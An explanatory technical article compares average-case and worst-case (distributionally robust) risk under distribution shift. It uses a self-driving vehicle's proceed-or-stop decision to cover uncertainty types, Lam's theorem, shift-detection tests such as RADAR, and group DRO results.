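# Worst-case and average-case risk under distribution shift: choosing a criterion and a measure of model uncertainty

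## The decision, the two risk criteria and what a shift changes

A machine-learning model uses patterns in past data to make predictions about new cases, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether the road ahead is clear. A person or a machine then acts on the prediction. If the new case comes from conditions unlike those that supplied the data, the model can be wrong more often than its tests suggested. Whoever acts on the prediction has to decide how to allow for this. They can choose the action with the lowest average loss, or the action whose loss stays tolerable in the worst situation they think possible. Both choices require a good estimate of the probabilities, but the second also requires a separate measure of how far off that estimate could be.

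### Loss and average-case risk

Suppose a vehicle drives itself, and its model reports that the road ahead is clear. The vehicle can proceed or stop. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, recommend starting from a decision like this one and only then asking how uncertain the model is, because they want a notion of uncertainty with a footing in actions and their consequences. Their set-up has a range of actions, something unknown on which the result depends, and a loss. The loss, ℓ(a, y), is a number for how bad action a turns out to be when y is the truth. For the vehicle, y is either a clear road or an obstacle that the model missed, and the losses are these:

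| | Road clear | Obstacle missed |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 |

Driving into a missed obstacle is a thousand times as bad as the delay from a stop, and only that ratio matters, not the units.

A probability distribution P assigns a probability to each possible truth. The average-case risk of an action is its expected loss under one such distribution, which is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

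R(a, P) = Σ P(y) × ℓ(a, y), with the sum running over every possible y

The only probability that matters here is p, the probability that there is an obstacle when the model has reported a clear road. Proceeding has an average-case risk of 1,000 × p and stopping has a risk of 1, so proceeding is better exactly when p is below 0.001.

Most machine learning methods aim to minimise this quantity. Nobody knows the true distribution, so engineers usually pick the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, which is called empirical risk minimisation. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2023) lists ways a good average can mislead. A classifier with the best possible error rate may still do badly on a rare class. A decision that is best on average may fail in a rare catastrophe, and a model that did very well in training could be disastrous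 after the distribution changes.

An expected loss also depends on which probabilities are used to calculate it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) separates subjective risk, which uses the model's own probabilities, from objective risk, which uses the true ones. If the vehicle's model put p at 0.0001 but the true value was 0.002, proceeding would have a subjective risk of 0.1 and an objective risk of 2. The vehicle should then stop, but minimizing subjective risk would lead it to drive on.

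### Three meanings of "worst case"

Worst-case risk replaces the single distribution with a set of them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this an ambiguity set: a family of distributions consistent with whatever information the decision-maker has. For a model in use, it contains the deployment distributions that the decision ought to withstand. Write U for the set. The worst-case risk of an action is the largest expected loss that any member of U produces:

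W(a, U) = the largest value of R(a, P) over all P in U

Distributionally robust optimisation means choosing the action (or the model) with the smallest W. The formula for W still averages over outcomes within each distribution in U, and the only pessimistic step is planning for the worst of those distributions.

People use "worst case" for two other things, and the three can lead to different decisions. In robust optimisation, which Kuhn and colleagues trace to a 1973 proposal by Soyster, the worst case ranges over outcomes. The decision-maker ignores probabilities and ranks each action by the largest loss that any possible outcome could cause. Someone who knows the distribution exactly can still use this criterion, but the answer is sometimes useless. Holland and Tanabe give the example of estimating the mean of a bell curve, with squared error as the loss. A draw can land arbitrarily far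 from any guess, so every guess has an infinite worst loss, and comparing worst losses cannot distinguish a sensible guess from an absurd one. Milder versions, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), average the loss over the worst few per cent of outcomes.

In research on adversarial examples, the worst case ranges over small changes to an individual input. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the ordinary goal of training as the average of ℓ(h(x), y) over pairs of an input x and its right answer y, where h(x) is the model's output. The adversarial goal puts a maximum inside that average:

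the average over (x, y) of [the largest ℓ(h(x + δ), y) over all permitted changes δ]

The standard case is a photograph with slightly altered pixels. Such alterations leave the mix of inputs unchanged, which is the limitation that matters under a shift. A model could withstand every such alteration to daytime photographs and still fail on photographs taken at night.

Worst-case risk becomes more cautious as U grows. It equals average-case risk when U contains a single distribution. If U contains every possible distribution, the worst of them puts all its weight on the worst outcome, and the problem becomes robust optimisation, which Kuhn and colleagues consider overly conservative for many practical purposes. Useful sets lie between these extremes. One option is to plan for the known subgroup of the data that the model handles worst. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*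 (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) places this option between robustness for single inputs and robustness for whole distributions.

A worst-case guarantee also covers only the distributions in U. If the true distribution is outside U, the real expected loss can be higher than W. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes risk, ambiguity and misspecification. A decision-maker who works with one distribution faces risk. One who trusts that some member of a set is right, but does not know which, faces ambiguity, which is the problem W addresses. If the true distribution may lie outside the set, the problem is misspecification. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) develops a theory for people who posit a set of models but fear that none of them is correct.

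### What a distribution shift changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one the model meets in use. System developers often assume there is none. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), they treat training, test and run-time data as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is drawn independently from the same distribution. Engineers also call this the closed-world assumption.

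A case consists of an input x, such as a camera image, and a label y, the right answer for it. Their joint probability splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

The main kinds of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation from input to label stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become common, but the correct label for any given image does not change.

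Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of a disease outbreak, in which more people have the disease but its symptoms don't change. A person with those symptoms is now more likely to have the disease, so a classifier that was reliable before the outbreak underestimates that probability.

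Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in the relation between input and label. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of asking a language model from before 2023 which team Messi plays for. The model may favour Paris Saint-Germain, although the right answer has since changed to Inter Miami.

Covariate shift and label shift are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference subtle. If obstacles become more common on the road, images of obstacles become more common too, so the inputs also change under label shift. The direction of causation is a fair guide to which kind of shift applies. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) pairs label shift with problems in which the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms and objects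 cause sensor readings. *Drift Happens* (2026), which covers data that change over time, notes that the kinds of shift rarely occur alone.

A shift can reverse the right decision even if the model is as good as before on every input. Suppose the vehicle's model misses an obstacle in 4 of every 10,000 clear reports by day and in 24 of every 10,000 at night. If 5% of the reports come at night, the overall rate is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 24 = 5 in 10,000, which is below the threshold of 10. On a route where 40% come at night, the same two rates give 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 24 = 12 in 10,000, so a vehicle that treats all clear reports alike should stop.

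### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The calculation above assumed that the rates were known. Usually they aren't, and it helps to distinguish that kind of ignorance from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare asking whether a coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give even odds on both, but could settle the second question with a dictionary. Uncertainty like that about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it. The coin is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which more data of the same kind would not remove.

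One prediction can contain both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote an example in which a weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best estimate but be very unsure of it because there is little data. For the vehicle, two camera images can look the same when only one of the roads is blocked, so there is aleatoric uncertainty about whether this road is blocked. Uncertainty about how often roads that look like this are blocked is epistemic.

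In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) lists noisy sensors and disagreement among the people who label the data as typical sources of aleatoric uncertainty. Typical sources of epistemic uncertainty are small training sets, rare classes and gaps in what the data cover. Valdenegro-Toro calls the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "predictive uncertainty".

The phrase "model uncertainty" has no settled meaning. Valdenegro-Toro uses it for all epistemic uncertainty, whereas Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it only for doubt about whether engineers chose the right type of model, and have another term for the error that comes from limited data. For someone making a decision, the most useful meaning is the total uncertainty that the model's prediction for the input at hand leaves them with, for both reasons. An uncertainty measure, such as entropy, is a rule that turns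 this total into a number or a set.

Under distribution shift, whether more data could reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions. All the training data come from the first region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In the second region, one hidden bit determines every label. The uncertainty about the second region is epistemic, since a single observation there would resolve it, but no amount of data from the first region would reduce it. Young also finds that when a small share of the samples comes from the second region, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to that share. Similarly, if a vehicle has been tested only in daytime, another million daytime approaches would tell its engineers little about how it performs at night.

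Some researchers would drop the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the field uses these two words for many different quantities, including the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited learning. Alamri and colleagues report that others defend the distinction and blame the particular mathematics used to express it. Choosing between average-case and worst-case risk requires only a rough version of the distinction, which is whether the decision-maker knows p or has only an estimate of it.

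### The vehicle's test results

Suppose engineers ran 10,000 test approaches in which the model classified the road as clear, and in 5 of them it had missed an obstacle. The estimate of p is then 5/10,000, or 0.0005. With only five misses this estimate is imprecise, and a 99% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.0001 to about 0.0014. If p were at the lower end, the chance of five or more misses would be about 1 in 200, as would the chance of five or fewer if p were at the upper end. The interval accounts only for sampling error in testing. It assumes that the test approaches came from the same distribution as the roads on which the vehicle will drive, and a shift such as the move to night driving could put p outside it.

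Even with no shift at all, the interval straddles the threshold of 0.001:

| Probability of a missed obstacle | Expected loss of proceeding | Expected loss of stopping | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (bottom of the interval) | 0.1 | 1 | Proceed |
| 0.0005 (estimate) | 0.5 | 1 | Proceed |
| 0.0014 (top of the interval) | 1.4 | 1 | Stop |

An engineer who minimises average-case risk under the estimate lets the vehicle proceed, because the expected loss is half that of stopping. A colleague who takes the whole interval as the ambiguity set compares the largest expected losses, 1.4 for proceeding and 1 for stopping, and has the vehicle stop. Both use the same model, test results and table of losses, so with 10,000 approaches the decision depends on the criterion they adopt. A longer test might end the disagreement, since 13 misses in 26,000 approaches would give the same estimate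 and bring the top of the interval just under 0.001.

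## Check whether deployment data will resemble the training data

A longer test would settle the disagreement between the two engineers only if the vehicle will later drive on roads like the ones in the test. If all approaches, past and future, are i.i.d., average-case and worst-case planning usually lead to the same action once the sample is large enough. Before choosing a criterion, the engineers should therefore ask whether the i.i.d. assumption is reasonable and how they would notice if it stopped being so.

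### What i.i.d. data provide

If the data are i.i.d., the average loss of a fixed action over n cases converges to its average-case risk as n grows. The typical error is proportional to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data makes the estimate about ten times as precise.

Choosing a model takes more than this, because engineers pick the model that did best on the data, and with many candidates, one may have a low training loss by luck. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, break down the excess risk, which is the chosen model's risk minus that of the best candidate. The chosen model has the lowest training loss, and the best candidate's training loss converges to its risk because it is one fixed model. With enough data, the excess risk can therefore be large only if the chosen model's training loss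 is far below its risk. To rule that out, engineers need training loss to be close to risk for all the candidates at once. Large i.i.d. samples ensure this if the range of candidates is not too rich, and empirical risk minimisation then finds a model nearly as good as the best candidate.

Bayesian updating has a similar benefit. If the truth is among the hypotheses considered, the posterior (the probabilities of the hypotheses given the data) concentrates on it. Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior for a smooth model approaches a bell curve whose width shrinks like 1/√n. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) applies this theorem to data-driven decisions. If the truth is not among the hypotheses, the posterior can concentrate just as firmly on a wrong one. Suppose an engineer considers only two values of p, 0.0001 and 0.0014, and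 gives them even odds. If the true value is 0.0005 and a million approaches contain 500 misses, the posterior odds are over 100 million to one in favour of 0.0014, and the engineer would have the vehicle stop when it should proceed.

The set of plausible distributions also shrinks. A practitioner can build the ambiguity set as a confidence region, such as a ball of distributions around the observed data large enough to contain the true one with 99% probability. Zeng and Lam explain that as the data grow, a suitable ball shrinks to a single distribution, and the worst-case solution approaches the best action for the true distribution.

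For the vehicle, the confidence interval for p serves as the ball. If the engineers extend their test to 1,000,000 approaches and find 500 missed obstacles, the estimate is still 0.0005, but the 99% interval now runs from about 0.00044 to 0.00056. Proceeding has an average-case risk of 0.5 under the estimate and a worst-case risk of 0.56 over the interval. Stopping has a risk of 1 in both cases, so both engineers now let the vehicle proceed.

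The closer p is to the threshold of 0.001, the longer the test has to be. If misses occurred at a rate of 0.0009, the engineers would need about 660,000 approaches to bring the top of the interval below the threshold. Disagreement matters less this close to the threshold, though, because proceeding would have an average-case risk of 0.9 and stopping a risk of 1.

### Exchangeability

Some methods need only exchangeable data, which is a weaker requirement than i.i.d. data. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if reordering the cases never changes their joint probability. Exchangeable cases all have the same distribution, as the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) explains, but they need not be independent. In a shuffled deck, for example, every position is equally likely to hold an ace, but an ace in one position makes an ace in the next less likely.

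Standard conformal prediction relies on exchangeability. The technique builds prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers that contain the true one with a chosen probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a split version, in which engineers fit a model on half of the data. For each case in the other half, they compute a score for how badly the true answer fits the model, such as the distance between the prediction and the true answer. With 99 scores and a target probability of 90%, they take the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. The prediction set for a new case contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

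If the order of the cases carries no information, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it falls within the cut-off at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is very poor, although the prediction sets then become large. The 90% is an average over possible calibration datasets and new cases. A guarantee for the engineers' particular calibration dataset requires i.i.d. data.

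Exchangeability offers little protection against a shift. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) describes it as a relatively modest extension of the i.i.d. assumption, and arguably no extension for infinite sequences. An infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had picked a distribution at random and then drawn every case from it independently. A move from day to night driving breaks exchangeability, because swapping a daytime case with a later night-time one would change the joint probability.

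Engineers often pool all their recordings, shuffle them and set some aside as a test set. Shuffling makes the test cases exchangeable with the rest, so a good result on them is no evidence that future roads will resemble the recorded ones. Holding out the most recent months, or a whole city, gives a more informative test.

### Lam's theorem

Lam proves that when data are i.i.d. and plentiful, and certain smoothness conditions hold, planning for a worst case cannot lead to better decisions on average, apart from gains too small to matter.

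The theorem concerns decisions that can vary continuously, such as the vehicle's speed. Let Z(x) be the average-case risk of decision x under the true distribution, and let x* be the decision that minimises it. Empirical optimisation chooses the decision with the lowest average loss in the data, just as empirical risk minimisation chooses a model. The optimality gap of a chosen decision x̂ is Z(x̂) − Z(x*), which is random because x̂ depends on the sample. Rival methods adjust empirical optimisation by an amount λ, such as the weight on a penalty or the radius of an ambiguity set, and reduce to it when λ is zero.

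Lam's abstract describes the rivals' gaps as "second-order stochastically dominated by empirical optimization". This means that anyone who prefers smaller gaps, and dislikes variability when the mean is the same, would at least weakly prefer the gap from empirical optimisation. Formally, in the large-sample limit,

the average of u(gap of empirical optimisation) ≤ the average of u(gap of the rival)

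for every function u that is convex and never decreases. Taking u(g) = g compares the mean gaps, and taking u(g) = g² puts extra weight on large ones. For example, a gap that is always 1 is preferable in this sense to a gap that is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 1, but the squares average 1 and 2. (Lam's formal definition uses "dominated" for the smaller loss, so the theorem's wording is the reverse of the abstract's. The ranking is the same.)

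The smoothness conditions require that Z is bowl-shaped around x* and that a small change in the data or in λ moves the chosen decision by a roughly proportional amount. The number of decision variables must also stay fixed while the sample grows, and λ must shrink to zero.

The reason for the result is easiest to see with a single decision variable. Near the bottom of the bowl, the gap is about h/2 times the squared error in x, where h is the curvature. The error of empirical optimisation is about Y/√n, where Y follows a bell curve centred on zero. The adjustment adds λK to this error, where K is how far the decision moves per unit of λ. Squaring the sum gives

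gap of the rival ≈ (h/2) × (Y²/n + λ²K² + 2λKY/√n)

The Y²/n term is the gap of empirical optimisation. The λ²K² term can only increase the gap. The last term averages zero for any given size of Y, because Y and −Y are equally likely, so it adds only variability. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the last two terms become negligible and the methods perform alike. If λ shrinks at the same rate or more slowly, the rival does worse.

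Lam applies the theorem to penalties such as the one in ridge regression, to distributionally robust optimisation with two common kinds of ball, and to Bayesian methods. Statisticians know that a small penalty can reduce the mean error of ridge regression. Lam explains that this is consistent with the theorem because the reduction is of order 1/n², while the gap is of order 1/n and the penalty adds fluctuations of order 1/n^1.5. With 10,000 cases, those orders are 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. Robust and regularised methods bring no first-order gain in the sense that any improvement, as a share of the gap, vanishes as n grows.

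*Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lam and Wang, 2026) identifies limits of the theorem. It shows that a first-order gain is possible if a method uses correct outside information relevant to the estimation error and its adjustment does not shrink as the sample grows. Whether a robust method meets these conditions depends on details such as the loss function and the noise distribution. In linear regression with squared error, one popular kind of ambiguity set gives a first-order gain when the noise has a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak and heavy tails) but not when it is normal. With absolute error, the reverse is true. A practitioner will rarely know the noise well enough to rely on such a gain.

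Yang and Yuan (2026), in *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, find a different exception, in which regret rises unusually slowly near the optimum and rare extreme observations distort the average. If regret rises with the fourth power of the error and the data have Laplace tails, plain averaging can have an expected regret of order 1/n in the worst case over a small, shrinking neighbourhood of distributions. Capping extreme observations before averaging reduces this to order 1/n².

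The vehicle can only proceed or stop, with no option in between, so the theorem does not cover its choice. The calculation with a million approaches leads to the same conclusion more directly. Both use the true average-case risk as the measure of performance. Lam's theorem is a strong reason not to use a worst-case method to achieve low average risk when data are plentiful and i.i.d., but it does not address whether low average risk is the right aim. Lam accepts that someone may prefer a reliable upper bound on the loss when the stakes are high, which distributionally robust optimisation can supply.

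### Where a large i.i.d. sample is not enough

Even without any shift, the two criteria can lead to different decisions, most simply when the sample is too small, like the original 10,000 approaches. When data are scarce, a robust method can sometimes do better even on average. Zeng and Lam simulated a problem in which the best decision has zero loss for every random input, while the loss of every other decision depends on the input. With 200 samples and very noisy inputs, the excess risk of empirical risk minimisation was around 10 and that of the robust method was below 10⁻²⁰. They tuned the size of the ambiguity set for the best result, and the problem suits the method because the best decision is also the safest. That may not be true for the vehicle, since stopping is safest but proceeding may be better on average.

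More data won't fix a misspecified model either, as the engineer with only two hypotheses found. Lam's theorem extends to misspecified parametric models, but it then compares each method with the best decision for the closest available model, which may be a poor decision on real roads.

An average can also hide a high risk on rare inputs. In the earlier example, the overall miss rate of 0.0005 averaged 0.0004 by day and 0.0024 at night. Proceeding every time has an average-case risk of 0.5, but a risk of 2.4 at night. With 5% of reports at night, a vehicle that proceeded by day and stopped at night would have a risk of 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43. Separate figures for day and night are enough to find this better rule, without any pessimism. Such figures are harder to get for rarer inputs. If one approach in 100,000 involves an overturned lorry, the million approaches include about ten of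 them. Even if the model missed all ten, they would make up only 2% of the 500 misses.

Finally, someone who knew p exactly might still refuse to minimise the average loss, because they care more about avoiding a very bad outcome than the table of losses implies. Lam thinks any such aversion belongs in the loss function. If the vehicle's owner squares the losses, a collision counts as 1,000,000 and a stop still counts as 1, so proceeding is better only when p is below one in a million. If p is 0.0005, the vehicle should stop, however much data confirms that figure.

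### Tests on inputs and on losses

No test can show in advance that deployment data will match the training data. Engineers can compare the first deployment data with the training data, and keep comparing as more arrives.

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly have come from the same distribution. It may compare averages or the whole distribution of a feature such as image brightness. For complex inputs, engineers can train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it beats guessing on images not used in training, the distributions differ. These tests need no labels and can be quick. If 5% of the training images were dark and 40% are dark on a new route, a hundred images are enough to make the change obvious. But with a large enough sample, the tests also detect harmless differences, such as a new colour of road sign.

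Monitoring losses shows more directly whether a shift is harmful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly tests whether the current expected loss is too far above the loss under the original conditions, and limits the probability of a false alarm. The method makes no specific assumptions about how the distribution changes.

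A shift can be hard to detect because serious losses may be rare. On the earlier route with more night driving, stopping is the better action, but the miss rate is only 12 in 10,000. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if it counts 11 or more misses in 10,000 labelled approaches. Without a shift, it would raise a false alarm about 1.4% of the time, but it would detect this shift only about 65% of the time. If the vehicle had been proceeding throughout, each of those misses would have been a collision.

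### Testing whether the decision is still good enough

Higher losses do not always call for a different action. If p rose from 0.0005 to 0.0008, a loss monitor would eventually detect the increase, but proceeding would still be better than stopping. The best action can also change while losses stay the same. A vehicle that always stops has a loss of 1 however safe the roads are. If p fell to 0.0001, its losses would not change, although proceeding would have a risk of only 0.1.

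Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, therefore test the optimality gap, which is how much worse the existing decision is than the best alternative under current conditions. Their method, RADAR, is for organisations that keep a decision in place for a long time because changing it is costly. It first uses inverse optimisation to estimate how the decision-maker weighed competing aims, such as cost against reliability, by finding the weights that bring the existing decision closest to optimal on the old data. It then splits the new data at random, using one half to find the best decision for current conditions and the other to compare that decision with the existing one. Using the same data for both steps would make the new decision look too good. RADAR raises an alarm if the difference in average loss exceeds a chosen tolerance by more than sampling error would explain.

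Zheng and colleagues compared RADAR with three other tests on a simulated stock problem. A shop divides its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories, and each unit of demand is represented by a picture of a product. In the harmless shift, the kinds of clothing change but the share of demand for each group does not, so the best allocation stays the same. In the harmful shift, the best allocation changes, but the loss from the existing allocation hardly changes. The table shows the share of 50 repetitions in which each test raised an alarm under a strong shift, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

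| Test | Alarms after the harmless shift | Alarms after the harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
| Change in the average input | 100% | 14% |
| Any change in the inputs | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the loss | 6% | 4% |

RADAR was the only test that distinguished the two shifts. It was barely better at detecting the harmful one than the test for any change in the inputs, so its advantage over that test is avoiding false alarms. It also needs a sizeable shift, since it detected the harmful one only 14% of the time at a third of the strength. The harmful shift was designed to be hard to detect by monitoring the loss, whereas many real shifts would visibly raise it.

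They also applied RADAR to records from the Atlanta police, who divided 78 patrol areas into six zones in December 2011 and kept that plan until March 2019. A standard test for change raised an alarm at every check from the start, so it couldn't have helped the department decide when to redraw the zones. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016. Workload became 18% more uneven across zones in 2017, and the department's 2019 plan reduced the imbalance by 43%. RADAR's alarm came before both the increase in imbalance and the new plan, as one would hope, but this is a single city, and nobody knows when the old plan became inadequate.

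The absence of an alarm from RADAR does not show that a decision is still good. Zheng and colleagues point out that there may be too little data, or that several sets of weights may explain the original decision equally well but lead to different conclusions about whether it is still adequate. More data from the new conditions would not resolve that ambiguity. The vehicle does not have this second problem, because its engineers have written down the losses.

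### What the checks miss before labels arrive

RADAR worked without labels in Atlanta because workloads and response times determined the loss. The vehicle's loss depends on whether there was an obstacle, which the camera image alone does not show. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, observe that labels are often late or missing, so engineers track the inputs instead, but a shift in the inputs does not reveal how it affects the model. The cause of the shift also matters, because more night driving and a faulty exposure setting would both darken the images, but only the fault needs repair. The paper proposes reproducing each kind of change on older, labeled data and measuring the model's performance there. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the performance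 estimates.

Another approach, proposed in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), is to sample several models compatible with the training data and track how much they disagree on new inputs. Rising disagreement suggests that the training data no longer determine the answer. The method is guaranteed to detect deterioration only under assumptions about how the distribution changes.

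Some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose cities begin to install thin barriers that the camera cannot pick up. The images look the same as before, but more of the roads are blocked. This is pure concept shift. Any check that uses only images and model outputs would give the same results with or without the barriers, so two-sample tests, disagreement between models and any measure of uncertainty that the model computes from the image cannot detect the shift. Detecting it requires labels or knowledge from outside the data.

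If the vehicle's engineers wait for labels to arrive on their own, they will learn of missed obstacles from collisions. They could instead have the vehicle stop at a random sample of the times it reports a clear road, and check the road with a second sensor or a human inspector. Each stop would do far less harm than a collision.

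## Describe the shifts the model may meet

A monitor detects a shift only after it has begun. Engineers who want a decision to withstand a shift from the first day must choose in advance which distributions to include in the ambiguity set U. There are several standard ways to do this.

### Balls around the data

The most common choice is every distribution within some distance of the training distribution P. One family of distances, the f-divergences, looks at the factor r = Q/P by which a new distribution Q multiplies the probability of each case. The ball of radius δ is

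U = all Q for which the average of f(r) under P is at most δ

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Cases may become more or less common in any combination that stays within the budget δ, but whatever has probability zero under P stays impossible. If P is the training set itself, the ball contains only reweighted versions of that set, as Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out. If no recorded image shows snow, no distribution in the ball does either.

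The radius is hard to choose well. When the share of night driving rises from 5% to 40%, the KL divergence from the old mix is 0.56. A ball of that radius also contains every other reweighting with the same divergence, including one in which 12% of clear reports miss an obstacle, although the true figure on the night route is 0.12%. Proceeding therefore has a worst-case risk of about 122 over this ball, but a risk of 1.2 under the shift the engineers had in mind. The gap arises because missed obstacles are so rare that multiplying their probability by more than 200 produces no more KL divergence than an eightfold rise in night driving.

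Wasserstein distances measure how far probability has to move. Given a cost c for turning one case into another, the simplest version is

W₁(Q, P) = the smallest average of c(case from P, case from Q) over all ways of pairing the two distributions

A Wasserstein ball can contain distributions with inputs that nobody has recorded, provided those inputs are close to recorded ones, but it excludes distributions that move much of the probability a long way. The choice of c determines which inputs count as close. Jo and colleagues compare images by a neural network's internal representation of them rather than by their pixels, and set c to infinity for any change of label, so label frequencies cannot change within their balls. *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) recommends Wasserstein sets to guard against small local changes and f-divergence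 sets to guard against errors in the probabilities of extreme losses.

In both families, a radius that shrinks as the sample grows covers only sampling error, so protecting against a real shift requires a fixed radius.

### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

In classification, an f-divergence ball may not change the outcome of training. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves this for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

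A classifier's worst-case error is its error rate after an adversary reweights the cases to make that rate as high as possible. Because every wrong answer has the same loss, the adversary simply moves weight from right answers to wrong ones. How much weight they can move depends only on the radius of the set of allowed shifts and the classifier's ordinary error rate. With a KL ball of radius 0.1, an error rate of 5% becomes about 17% in the worst case, and one of 10% becomes about 26%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, so both criteria pick the same one, unless the ball is so large that the classifiers tie at a worst-case error of 100%.

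Engineers usually train with a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that, for a broad class of substitutes, robust training still leads to the best classifier for the training distribution when the true distribution is known and the model can represent any function. When data are limited and a binary classifier can represent only some functions, any solution that robust training reaches is also one that ordinary training could reach with a steeper loss. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but does not in general make its error rate more robust.

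The result depends on the loss having two values and on the adversary being able to reweight every case separately. It does not carry over to regression, where the loss used in training is often the one that matters in use. It also does not cover the vehicle's choice, because the losses there are 0, 1 and 1,000, and a large enough ball changes the decision from proceeding to stopping. For classification, Hu and colleagues propose restricting the adversary with assumptions about the structure of the shift.

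### Mixtures of known groups

A simple restriction is to let only the mix of known groups change. If the groups have distributions P₁ to Pₘ, the set is

U = all mixtures β₁P₁ + … + βₘPₘ, with weights that are at least zero and sum to 1

The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' expected losses, so it can never exceed the largest of them:

W(a, U) = the largest R(a, P_g) over the groups g

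For the vehicle, with day and night as the groups, proceeding has a worst-case risk of 2.4, so the vehicle should stop. If engineers know that the night share will stay between 5% and 40%, they can limit the weights to that range, which lowers the worst-case risk to 1.2. Proceeding is better when the night share is below 30%. The set excludes changes within a group, so it doesn't protect against fog unless fog has its own group.

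In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to minimise the loss of the worst group, a method called group DRO. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background.

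Group DRO helped little at first, because large networks fitted nearly every training example and left almost no training loss to reduce in any group. On CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO did better than ordinary training once Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or strongly penalised large network weights. The table gives each method's test accuracy under whichever of these settings was best for its worst group. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

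| Dataset | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Ordinary training, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Later comparisons suggest that much of this gain comes from giving rare groups more weight, with or without a worst-case objective. In results collected in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), simple reweighting of the groups came within five points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (87.6% against 91.4%) and CelebA (84.3% against 88.9%). It trailed by more on MultiNLI (69.6% against 77.7%) but was slightly ahead on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments (72.0% against 70.0%).

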